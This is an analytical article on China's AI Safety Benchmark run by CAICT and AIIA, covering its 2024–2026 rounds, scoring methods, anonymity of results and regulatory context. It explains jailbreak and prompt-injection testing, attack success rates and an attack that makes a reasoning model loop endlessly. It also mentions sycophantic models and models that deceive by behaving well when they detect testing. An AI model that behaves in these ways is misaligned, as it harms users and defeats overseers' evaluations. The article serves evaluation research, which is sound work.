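# The second round of China's AI Safety Benchmark (CAICT and AIIA, 2024)

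## The benchmark and its first round, April 2024

The AI Safety Benchmark is a Chinese series of safety tests for large AI models. Two linked bodies launched it in 2024: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together companies and academic institutions. At first they ran it quarterly. The first round tested eight language models (systems that read and write text) on several thousand questions, and CAICT released the results on 10 April. The results of the second round, for April to June, followed on 30 July, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024). That survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers Chinese organisations whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety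 institutes. It also describes the first round's design.

### CAICT, AIIA and the companies

CAICT has worked as an outside evaluator of AI systems since 2018. Its experts also publish articles setting out the ministry's view of current technology questions and contribute to policy and legislation. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, credits CAICT with a central role in national standards, safety evaluations and companies' safety commitments. However, the power to keep a chatbot off the Chinese market belongs to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, rather than to CAICT.

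CAICT leads AIIA, and the two do much of their work together. The alliance is large and loose. A 2021 count found more than 500 members, most of them big companies that do not specialise in AI. The alliance is useful to CAICT because it gets firms to take part. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, makes this point in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, citing the alliance as one reason CAICT has updated its tests more regularly than other Chinese groups. CAICT developed the benchmark jointly with AIIA's Safety Governance Committee.

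Companies have a reason to volunteer, because they use their scores to show potential customers the quality of their products, according to several experts cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. They were already using CAICT results this way before the safety tests. TechNode's *Qihoo 360's new AI product becomes first in China to pass industry* (2023) reported that in June 2023 the security company Qihoo 360 became the first Chinese developer whose language model passed a CAICT evaluation of "basic capabilities". In March 2024 a trade site announced with the words "Highest level!" that a Baidu product had passed another CAICT evaluation. By that month CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax.

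CAICT's testing platform is called Fangsheng (方升), after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. It appears to be the third version of a system CAICT launched in 2022, and it covers model capability, product maturity and safety. CAICT first published the AI Safety Benchmark separately and later made it Fangsheng's safety component. In a mid-2024 research report on the platform, CAICT listed support for regulation as one of Fangsheng's four purposes. It also compared the hidden safety risks of AI to a sword of Damocles and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's worry that AI might take over from humanity.

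### What 安全 covers

The "safety" in the benchmark's English name translates 安全 (ānquán), which means both safety and security. Ding's newsletter now often writes "safety/security" to keep both meanings. The Chinese term also covers things that an English speaker would call neither. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard that requires developers to guard against 31 main risks. Some match international practice, but at the top of the list are violations of "core socialist values", which include "undermining national unity and social stability".

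CAICT's benchmark is similarly broad. It originally covered science and technology ethics, data security and content security. Content security comprised "values" and illegal activity, and in later material CAICT refers to politically sensitive content under the same heading. A good score therefore may not mean what it would on a British or American test. Some faults, such as leaking personal data, count as faults anywhere, but in other categories the result depends on who is judging.

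### Questions, models and scores

CAICT announced the first results on WeChat under the title "AI Safety Benchmark权威大模型安全基准测试首轮结果正式发布" (roughly, "First-round results of the authoritative AI Safety Benchmark for large models officially released"). AIIA published ten questions and answers about the test a week later. English-language coverage appeared almost at once in Ding (2024), *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark*, dated 15 April, and in Concordia AI's newsletter, which called the test an industry benchmark.

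The full question bank held 400,000 items in Chinese, spread over text, images and video. The first round drew on a small part of it: 7,343 questions, or about 600 for each of twelve categories if CAICT divided them evenly. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists the categories as follows:

- personally identifiable information and corporate confidentiality
- intellectual property
- ethnic, religious and gender bias
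- psychological pressure
- anti-human tendencies
- public order and morality
- dangerous chemicals
- pornographic content and violent content

No category on this list has a political name, although the benchmark's framework included "values". CAICT may have put political questions under public order and morality, or it may have left them out of the published round.

The eight models were a mixed group. Their sizes, in parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), differed by a factor of twelve.

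| Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | Alibaba | 72 billion |
| 360gpt-pro | Qihoo 360 | 70 billion |
| SenseChat-32K | SenseTime | 70 billion |
| InternLM | Shanghai AI Lab | 20 billion |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 13 billion |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 13 billion |
| AquilaChat2 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 7 billion |
| ChatGLM3 | Zhipu | 6 billion |

Anyone could download six of the eight models (all but those from Qihoo 360 and SenseTime), so CAICT could have tested those six without help from their developers. The eight included no model from Baidu, one of China's best-known developers and a frequent partner of CAICT.

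Each model received two scores. The Responsibility Score (负责度评分) is the share of questions that a model answers accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score (安全评分) also gives credit for refusals. If a model faces N questions, answers A of them well and refuses R, then

Responsibility = A / N

Safety = (A + R) / N

The Safety Score can never be lower than the Responsibility Score, and the gap between them is the model's refusal rate. A hypothetical model that handles 6,000 of the 7,343 questions well, refuses 1,000 and fails on 343 would have a Responsibility Score of about 82% and a Safety Score of about 95%. A model that refused everything would score 0% on Responsibility and 100% on Safety, so the two scores together are more useful than either alone because they show when a developer has made a model safe by making it useless. As the measures are worded, a harmless but wrong answer counts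 against both scores, so a weak model could look unsafe merely because it lacked knowledge.

Much also depends on the meaning of "appropriately". This is fairly easy to judge for dangerous chemicals but harder for public order and morality. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that institutions linked to the Chinese party-state may draw the line differently there from institutions in democracies.

CAICT published the scores without naming the models that earned them, and the survey does not reproduce the figures. Outsiders could not tell how the one American model compared with the seven Chinese ones, or whether larger models did better than smaller ones.

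Organisations outside China also published anonymous scores. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that in May 2024 the British AI Safety Institute released results for five leading models, identified only by colour. The industry consortium MLCommons withheld names from a Chinese-language safety test because, according to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the test was still in development. Anonymity probably makes it easier to recruit companies, since a poor result won't harm their public reputation.

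It has a particular drawback in CAICT's case, because CAICT works closely with the firms it tests. In December 2023, four months before the release, SenseTime and CAICT published a joint report on trustworthy large models, *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), which named Alibaba among its main contributors. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped to publish Fangsheng. SenseTime, Alibaba and the Academy each had a model in the first round. There is no sign that CAICT favoured any of them, but outsiders could not check, for instance by putting similar questions to a named model and comparing the result with its published score.

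### Rights or power

Two items in the benchmark drew attention abroad because they seemed to relate to fears that AI systems might act against people. *Abandoned?*, ChinAI's 2025 review of three Chinese safety benchmarks, translates them as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity" and cites them as evidence that the April 2024 round was relatively comprehensive. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates the first item as "appeals for rights".

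The disagreement is over one character. CAICT wrote 权利诉求, in which 权利 (quánlì) means "rights", but 权力, which means "power", is pronounced the same way. A typing error is conceivable, since CAICT's infographic contained two others, one of which confused the homophones for "explosives" and "violence". Concordia AI, which surveyed papers up to May 2024, also found that Chinese researchers were paying more attention to power-seeking in safety evaluations. But at least two Chinese legal writings use 权利诉求 for the idea that AI systems might ask people to grant them rights, so "appeals for rights" is the safer reading.

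Either way, it is unclear what a result would have meant. CAICT may have counted how often a model produced text that asked for personhood or expressed hostility to humans. It may have been concerned that such text was a symptom of something in the model, or only that users would take it for one. CAICT's framework later grouped the two items under "AI consciousness", but that label doesn't show which concern it had. The first round also may not have tested both items. The twelve categories above include "anti-human tendencies" but nothing on rights or power, so that item may have been part of the framework without contributing to the April scores.

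### Plain questions and deliberate attacks

A *jailbreak attack* is an input written to make a model produce something its safety training should make it refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction. *Prompt injection* places instructions in a model's input, sometimes hidden in a web page the model reads, to try to override those from its developer or user. Testers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. With *multimodal models*, which handle images or other media as well as text, attackers can also put requests in those media.

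Accounts conflict on whether the first round tested safeguards against attacks such as prompt injection. Ding writes in ChinAI's 2026 issue that CAICT's first batch of tests in 2024 did. But the twelve categories described in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* are all subjects, and none is a method of attack. When CAICT invited companies to the third-quarter test in August 2024, its notice also showed "attack methods", including prompt injection and jailbreaks, as an addition to the existing tests of input prompts. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives the more specific account, and Ding may be referring loosely to the whole of that year's testing. The April scores are therefore most likely based on questions put directly, without attack methods.

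The first round had no disguised versions of its questions, so its results may show how a model responds to straightforward requests without showing how it responds to someone trying to get around its safeguards. A model can learn to refuse a familiar wording and still comply when the same request is disguised. Such a model could have earned the same Safety Score as one that refuses both versions.

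Adversarial tests in Chinese already existed by then. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built *SC-Safety* from 4,912 open-ended questions, with multi-turn conversations in which the questioner pushes the model towards an unsafe reply. The full version of S-Eval, a later benchmark, separates 10,000 base prompts in each language from 100,000 attack prompts, so a tester can directly compare a model's failures with and without an attack (*S-Eval Leaderboard*).

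Scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) includes results from Stanford's HELM Safety suite in which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored 0.98 out of 1 on one set of harmful requests, SimpleSafetyTests, and 0.47 on another, HarmBench. GPT-5 scored 1.00 and 0.98, so the two models look almost identical on the easier set. An attack success rate also depends on the test, since a low rate can mean a robust model or a weak attack. Liu and colleagues (2025) use the rate to grade test sets: they run several Chinese benchmarks against ChatGPT and treat a higher rate as a sign of a better benchmark. To get closer to what matters in practice, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a given model reliably.

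CAICT's later work suggests that the omission mattered. In a November 2025 report, translated by Ding, it said that one Chinese reasoning model released that year produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher, or three times as high, when testers tried to coax it into doing so. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, observed that ordinary users can jailbreak a model with simple everyday language, so anyone can become an attacker. CAICT had recognised part of the problem in 2024, when its report with Alibaba Cloud, *大模型安全研究报告* (2024), listed injected instructions among the new risks that large models had brought.

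## The second round: jailbreak attacks and multimodal models

It is unclear whether CAICT and AIIA added deliberate attacks to the benchmark in the second quarter of 2024. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives the round's release date as 30 July, which is the firmest fact about it. CAICT's announcement of the results would probably show what the round contained, but the two other relevant accounts, a summary of a talk by a CAICT director and CAICT's annual report on AI, do not reproduce the announcement, name the models or give any scores. The evidence that CAICT tested jailbreaks or multimodal models that quarter is therefore indirect, and it is weaker for multimodal models.

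### Wei Kai's talk in Shanghai

On 5 July 2024, 25 days before the release, Wei Kai, director of CAICT's AI Research Institute, presented the benchmark's second-quarter focus at a forum during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to a summary by the forum's host, Concordia AI (2024), he emphasised the benchmark's role in assessing "red lines or bottom lines" in the development and use of AI, and its focus on societal ethics. He also discussed how poorly people understand the performance of models whose abilities are changing fast. The summary includes no remarks by him on jailbreaks or multimodal models.

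That omission is only weak evidence, since the summary covers most speakers in two or three sentences. But other speakers discussed both subjects at the forum, so Concordia AI would have had some reason to mention any new tests Wei announced in either area. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stressed how fragile existing safety methods are under attack. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Lab presented work on testing models that combine vision and language. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended testing adversarial as well as normal use.

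CAICT uses "red lines" for a category of content, alongside information leakage and social ethics. In international discussions of AI safety, the phrase often refers to dangerous things that an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission. Wei's emphasis on red lines is therefore not evidence that the second round tested for loss of control.

### What CAICT's totals imply

CAICT described the benchmark again in its annual report on AI, *人工智能发展报告（2024 年）* (2024), published that December. The report divides the test into two dimensions. The content dimension had more than 500,000 test inputs, up from 400,000 in the first round. The "model safety" dimension combined 16 attack methods with more than 80 attack templates, which testers can reuse with different requests. By August, CAICT had tested 25 open and closed models from China and abroad.

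Both of Wei's themes belong to the content dimension, so his talk, or Concordia AI's summary of it, may have covered only half of the test.

The total of 25 also gives a rough idea of the second round's size. The first round had eight models from eight developers, which leaves 17 that CAICT added between April and August. The second round was the only complete round in that period, so most of the 17 probably entered then. The round may have been larger than 17 if CAICT retested some of the original eight, or smaller if CAICT had already begun testing for the third quarter. The report does not say which developers took part.

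The attacks are harder to date. CAICT lists the 16 methods just before the August total, so they may have been in use by then. But the report came out in December, and the figures may include work from the autumn. The August invitation presented attack methods as an addition to existing tests, which is ambiguous. If "existing" meant everything up to July, jailbreaks arrived in the third quarter. If CAICT was comparing its new framework with the April one, they could have arrived in the second quarter. The invitation is slight evidence for the third quarter.

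Even less information is available about multimodal models. CAICT had material for testing them, since its question bank contained images and video from the start, but the December report does not say how many of the 25 models could handle images. ChinAI describes CAICT testing multimodal models and prompt injection, but that was in the fourth-quarter round, so it is not evidence about the second.

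### Scoring a jailbreak test

Whenever CAICT began its attack tests, the results would have depended on several choices that a single percentage does not reveal.

A jailbreak test starts with a set of harmful requests. The tester gives the model each request first plainly and then inside an attack, and records the answers. Because the request is the same both times, a rise in harmful answers can be attributed to the attack, apart from random variation in the model's replies. A judge decides which answers were harmful, and the tester calculates the attack success rate from those verdicts.

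Suppose that a tester has 200 harmful requests and four attack templates. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What the tester counts | Total | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Attack attempts (200 requests × 4 templates) | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Requests for which at least one template worked | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The tester could truthfully report either that 20% of attempts succeed or that at least one template succeeds on 45% of requests. The 45% figure is closer to what an attacker who can keep trying would achieve, since they need only one template to work.

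The average also depends on how good the templates are. If the tester added four more templates that never worked, the number of attempts would double to 1,600 and the success rate would fall to 10%, although the model would be no safer. CAICT's total of more than 80 templates therefore shows that it worked on variety, but not how hard the test was, because a few strong templates could be more demanding than 80 weak ones.

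Applying 80 templates to all 7,343 questions from the first round would produce 587,440 prompts for each model, so CAICT may well have used a sample. If so, its choice of sample would have affected the scores. S-Eval, the Chinese test that separates base prompts from attack prompts, comes in four sizes so that testers can run fewer prompts. According to the *S-Eval Leaderboard*, the smallest has 1,000 base prompts and 10,000 attack prompts in each language, and the other sizes keep the same ratio.

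People can judge a few hundred answers, but large tests usually need a model as the judge. CAICT notes in its report that MLCommons used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, for an early version of its benchmark, which had more than 43,000 prompts. S-Eval's designers released their own judge model, Octopus, in 2025 so that other testers could reproduce their assessments.

A judge's mistakes distort some results more than others. Suppose the judge in the invented example misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The success rate under attack would then appear as 22% instead of 20%. But the failure rate on plain requests would appear as about 9% instead of 5%, because nearly all of those answers are harmless and the judge would wrongly flag some of them. The attack would therefore appear to multiply the failure rate by a little over two instead of by four.

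CAICT's first-round scores cannot be converted directly into attack success rates. Harmless but wrong answers lowered the Safety Score, so a model that scored 80% could have an attack success rate well below 20% on the same prompts. A model that refuses everything would do well on either measure, so CAICT would still have needed something like its Responsibility Score alongside an attack success rate.

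### Adding images

A multimodal test can use the same arithmetic, but each test item has more parts. A request may be split between a picture and a sentence that each look harmless alone, so the tester and the judge have to consider them together. A model may also have learned to refuse a written request but not the same request in an image.

In mid-2024, there were few established tests of how well multimodal models resist attacks. That September, a report by CAICT and Alibaba Cloud described tests of robustness (whether a model still behaves correctly under attack or in unusual conditions) as fairly mature for language models but at an early stage of research for multimodal ones. The report named several datasets for language models and none for multimodal ones. If CAICT did test multimodal models in the second quarter, it probably had to design much of the test itself.

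In June 2024 a team led by Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University released MultiTrust, which assesses multimodal models on truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* (2024) reported. Another Chinese test, *SafeBench*, from Beihang University, has 2,300 harmful text-image pairs across 23 risk scenarios. Several language models deliberate as a jury on whether an answer is harmful. This should make the result less dependent on the quirks of one judge, though models with similar training may share blind spots.

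SafeBench tested 18 open models and six commercial ones, and published their names. According to its *Benchmark Results*, the attack success rate was 0.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the worst of the commercial models. For ShareGPT4V, an open model, it was 38.8%. These models are now old, but the results show how much the choice of model could matter to a user in 2024. The gap between the two American commercial models is small enough that a slightly different judge might change it, but that probably wouldn't explain ShareGPT4V's much higher rate.

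More recent tests routinely combine plain requests with attacks. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tests models on standard safety benchmarks and established jailbreaks, and assesses safety in 18 languages. It includes Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8. Researchers can evidently name Chinese models alongside American ones, at least when they do not depend on the developers' cooperation.

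### JailBench

*JailBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, February 2025), a safety test from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, gives a useful comparison with CAICT's disclosures. The researchers designed it for Chinese, whose complex expressions they considered a reason for having separate benchmarks. They published 10,800 queries and reported an attack success rate of 73.86% against ChatGPT.

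CAICT's collection of inputs was more than 46 times as large as JailBench's, and CAICT had tested 25 models by August 2024. But outsiders can do more with JailBench. They can read the queries, remove those that seem harmless or badly worded, and run the rest on a newer model. If they suspect that the judge was too strict, they can collect new answers and have people assess them. They can't rerun CAICT's tests from its totals, and the December report gives no success rate for any of the 16 methods.

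Liu and colleagues regarded a high rate as the mark of a good test, so the 73.86% figure does not mean that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to three-quarters of the harmful requests it received from ordinary users. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT was less safe than a model with a lower rate on CAICT's test, because the two tests used different questions, attacks and judges.

Publishing the queries also lets developers train their models to refuse those particular ones. The success rate may then fall without the models getting much better at resisting new attacks. CAICT notes in its report that MLCommons keeps part of its test hidden to make the results trustworthy. The report with Alibaba Cloud recommends updating safety datasets regularly because methods of attack keep changing. A sensible compromise would be to publish the scoring rules and a sample of the queries, and keep the rest secret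 for the actual test.

### Anonymous scores

CAICT does not publicly attribute scores to companies in its quarterly results, according to ChinAI. This anonymity protects developers from embarrassment. The tester could name the models and still keep the questions secret to prevent developers from training on them.

So even with the full table of second-round scores, an outsider could not tell whether a developer had fixed the problems that CAICT found in April, because they could not match its model across the two rounds. A lower average in July could come from harder questions, the addition of weaker models or both. As in the first round, no one could check a score by testing the same model.

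Anonymity also lets developers with low scores keep quiet while those with high scores advertise theirs, so buyers hear mainly about the successes. This would matter less if CAICT published a list of participants, because buyers could at least ask developers that hadn't announced a score for their results.

CAICT gives no reason for withholding names in its December report. Wei came closest to giving one at the Shanghai forum, where he argued that outside testers act as a bridge and supply a public good, which can make safety cheaper for industry. But he was defending outside testing in general, not anonymity. Still, if the benchmark's main purpose is to help developers find and fix faults, private results serve it well. MLCommons withheld names because its Chinese-language test was still under development. That reason would also have applied to CAICT's benchmark in July 2024, when it was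 only a few months old.

That reason weakens as a test matures, and the argument about helping developers leaves out the people who rely on their models. A hospital choosing between two chatbots gains little from learning that one of 25 anonymous models is easy to jailbreak. CAICT could have served both groups by giving developers a fixed period to repair their models and then publishing the names. Software security researchers often disclose new flaws this way.

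## Later rounds, from late 2024 to 2026

In its round for the fourth quarter of 2024, CAICT tried several methods of attack, including prompt injection, on nine multimodal models and seven language models, according to ChinAI's 2025 review of Chinese safety benchmarks. No later round with known results covered both attacks and multimodal models. CAICT instead published results on one subject at a time.

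| Round | Results published | Models | Subject | Attack methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2024 | Date unclear | 16 | Resistance to attacks | Several, including prompt injection |
| First quarter 2025 | 8 May 2025 | Number unclear | Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | None reported |
| Coding test | July 2025; in full that November | 15 | Faulty code and misuse | 13 |
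| First quarter 2026 | Early 2026 | Number unclear | Agents on users' devices | Malicious tasks; methods unclear |
| Third quarter 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 26 | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | None reported |

The third quarter of 2024 is missing from the table. CAICT probably published results for it, since it invited companies to a test that August and, according to ChinAI, releases results every quarter. ChinAI gives no details of them.

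### From attacks to hallucination

DeepSeek-VL-Chat was one of the nine multimodal models in the fourth-quarter round, but the scores were anonymous, so its score can't be identified. ChinAI gives no success rates for the attacks, so its coverage doesn't show whether adding images made models easier to attack.

According to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, the multimodal part of the benchmark covers both image-to-text models, which answer questions about pictures, and text-to-image models, which make pictures from written requests. The two types need different judges because the possible harm from a text-to-image model is in the picture itself.

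The next round, published on 8 May 2025, reported only on hallucination. In its January 2026 report, CAICT distinguishes two kinds. A *factual* hallucination contradicts the facts, and a tester can find it by comparing the answer with a trusted source or a bank of standard answers. A *faithfulness* hallucination conflicts with what the user supplied, for example when a model adds a claim to its summary of a document. Testers find this kind by comparing the answer with the user's input and the earlier conversation.

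CAICT found hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal ones. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, an early 2026 issue on CAICT's work, adds that all 15 models in one set of results had rates above 10%, and that these rates varied widely. Neither source links these figures to the May release, so they may come from a later test.

Hallucination matters to a hospital or a bank, but it happens without anyone attacking the model, so a model could do well on this test and still be easy to jailbreak. There are therefore no attack-test results for the first quarter of 2025.

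### The coding-model test

The July 2025 round tested models with attacks again, but only in coding. CAICT released results for 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It published the full results on 24 November with a long report on AI safety.

The benchmark's coding test set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 kinds of ordinary programming work and 13 methods of attack. CAICT made risky samples from code fragments in open-source projects and used prompt attacks to produce malicious instructions.

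The models wrote code from a description (text-to-code), rewrote existing code (code-to-code), and described code in words (code-to-text). CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as help with malware.

CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, and the group as medium risk overall. "Controllable" is apparently the best of the four grades, since both ChinAI and AI Safety in China list it before "low". Neither gives the thresholds between grades or explains how CAICT weighed faulty code against malware, so two models with the same grade could have quite different problems.

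The worst results came from text-to-code tasks. AI Safety in China reported that non-experts could obtain working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs needed no changes to cause real harm. It is unclear whether the 9.5% is a share of all outputs or only of the working ones. In the second case, only about 3% of all attempts produced code that was ready to use.

Models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks. In code-to-code tasks, they resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time. These are poor results for any model that the public can download, but working out how much the attacks contributed would require the refusal rate for the same requests without an attack.

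CAICT's report warned that coding models could make autonomous, large-scale cyberattacks possible. The test is only partial evidence for that, because someone with a harmful program still has to find a target and get past its defences.

Most of the results in the November report are anonymous, according to ChinAI, but a little can be inferred from the number of models each developer had. Eleven models were rated medium or high risk. DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models between them, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. Nothing can be inferred this way about Zhipu, because its four models could have received all four of the better ratings or none of them.

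### A 200% rise from what?

Outside coding, the November report's main figure on attacks is a 200% rise in harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, when testers tried to induce such output. ChinAI's account of the report does not name the model or give the baseline.

The most natural baseline is the same model's rate when testers made their requests plainly, which would mean the attacks tripled the rate. But CAICT could instead have compared the model with an earlier one, or with models that do not reason, under the same attacks. The figure would then show whether newer or reasoning models are less safe, but not how much the attacks changed the rate.

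Even on the natural reading, the figure omits the actual rates, which matter most. A rate that triples might go from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. The starting rate can't have been above about 33%, since no rate can exceed 100%, but that still leaves a wide range. A developer could use the figure as a reason to investigate, but a customer could not use it to decide whether the model was safe enough.

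CAICT also tested DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, jointly with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". Users may be able to read the reasoning, but a tester who scores only final answers would miss the sensitive material in it. CAICT counts a broad range of content as sensitive, so the 6% should not be read as a rate of dangerous output.

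The report also covered an attack on R1 that need not produce any harmful content. Researchers at Peking University found that a short, innocuous phrase or random garbled characters could make the model reason without stopping. This could tie up a provider's computers, but an attack success rate based on harmful answers would not count it.

### Whether the scope shrank

In a 2025 review, Ding judged that the benchmark's scope was shrinking because the May release on hallucination looked narrow beside the first round. Ding repeated the judgement in early 2026 after translating the first half of CAICT's governance report, where the only benchmark results were on hallucination.

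Ding withdrew it in March 2026 after finding the coding results. The correction may be too harsh on the original article. The 2025 review cites nothing later than 8 May, and if it came out before the coding results were published in July, Ding could not have overlooked them.

Concordia AI thought that CAICT's published results had narrowed. It wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, in 2026 that the previous year's results covered only hallucination and the security of coding models. That is slightly overstated, since the November report also included the figures on reasoning models, but those were isolated numbers and Concordia AI's main point is right. The first round covered subjects such as privacy, bias and dangerous chemicals. CAICT is not known to have published new scores on any of these in 2025, and the coding test, though detailed, could not replace them.

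By January 2026, more than 30 organisations had joined in launching the benchmark. CAICT then had more than a million test items, about double its total of December 2024, and over 20 attack methods, up from 16. The results it published over this period nevertheless covered fewer subjects. It may have used the material in tests whose results it gave only to the developers.

### AI Safety Benchmark 2.0

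CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February 2026. Concordia AI called it the most comprehensive overhaul so far. It kept three dimensions, namely content safety, adversarial safety (resistance to attacks) and application safety, and added three more:

- *frontier safety*, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains
- *scenario safety*, for particular sectors such as energy, finance and transport
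- *safety in emerging applications*, meaning agents and the platforms that run them

CAICT's January report describes version 2.0 slightly differently, dating the framework to 2025 and listing five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. "Protection" probably corresponds to adversarial safety. Agents may have been part of "application" in January and become a separate dimension by February. Both descriptions appear to include attack testing.

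The frontier dimension is the biggest change of direction. In a November 2025 report, CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tended to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrated on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. It also gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. The report still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, so adding the subject to the benchmark three months later doesn't necessarily mean that CAICT had changed its mind.

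Frontier safety needs different tests from content safety. A deceptive model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. CAICT's January report describes several methods that researchers have proposed in response. Testers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, and then compare its behaviour. They can also disguise a test as a routine task to reveal abilities the model might otherwise hide, or monitor its written reasoning as well as its answers. Many of the methods come from American organisations, and CAICT does not say that its benchmark uses them.

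The first tests after the overhaul covered much less than the framework. Concordia AI noted that the categories announced for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new risks, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. ChinAI describes a batch of assessments planned for June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies could register for tests of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for building large models. Other tests in the batch seem to have been about AI capabilities, such as automating security work or writing code without human help.

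It is unclear whether CAICT published results from that batch, and no separate second-quarter round is known. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a different institute under the same ministry began recruiting partners in July for its own benchmark, which is meant to cover jailbreaks.

### Agents and sycophancy

CAICT's initial results for the first quarter of 2026 covered on-device agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's phone or computer. According to Concordia AI's summary, which gives no figures, the agents seldom generated harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

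This finding is useful even without numbers because it suggests that good results on a chatbot test may not carry over to agents. A request to forward a file or change a setting can be harmful without containing any words that a model has learned to avoid, so the agent has to understand what the action would do.

The summary leaves out whether the malicious tasks came from open user requests or from prompt injection. Prompt injection was a concern in China at the time. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw, an agent then spreading quickly in the country, leak data. Outside the quarterly rounds, CAICT worked with two universities to disclose and patch a vulnerability in OpenClaw, and AIIA ran security tests aimed at cloud providers.

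The latest known round, for the third quarter of 2026, tested 26 models for sycophancy. CAICT checked whether they kept to the facts, their own judgement and their principles. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) reported on 5 November that the models gave in to the user 9.4% of the time on average, and that the worst model did so 25.5% of the time. The article does not name any companies.

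The average of 9.4% is misleading because the models fell into two groups. Fourteen of the 26 models had rates above 10%, including six at 15% or more, while 11 had rates of 5% or less and only one was in between. Based on the published figures, the average within the worse group must have been between about 13% and 17%.

Sycophancy and the inducement attacks of 2025 both involve a model giving in to the user. But a model that agrees with a user's mistaken claim won't necessarily help that user make a weapon. CAICT could find out whether models with one weakness tend to have the other by running its jailbreak tests on the same 26 models.

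## Where the benchmark stands among China's rules and voluntary tests

Companies sign up for CAICT's tests voluntarily, and no known rule requires them to take part. Chinese law does require separate safety tests of public AI services, and developers are accountable for these to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

### Filing with the regulator

In July 2023 the Chinese government issued interim measures on generative AI services. According to a Guangzhou government guide to the procedures, anyone who offers a service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" must assess its safety and file it with the authorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, explains that in practice this duty covers publicly available chatbots and image generators.

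A service built on its provider's own model normally needs *filing* (备案), which goes through the provincial internet office to the national CAC. An app that only calls a model already on file needs *registration* (登记) with the local office. English-language accounts often call both procedures "registration".

Concordia AI compares filing to a licensing regime. The developer submits a safety assessment and gives regulators access to the model before launch so they can check its performance. Both the provincial and the national office must approve.

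By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing, 238 of them in that year. The total reached 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and local offices had registered another 955 apps, according to the CAC's notice on filings for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By comparison, CAICT's latest known round of the benchmark covered 26 models.

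The CAC names the services that pass but doesn't publish their test scores. CAICT publishes scores without names, so a buyer can't combine the two to find out how well a particular service did.

The CAC also acts against services already on the market. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

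### The compulsory tests in mid-2024

The interim measures leave the content of the safety assessment to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a technical document from TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI safety. TC260 released the document on 29 February 2024, so this version applied when CAICT ran its second round.

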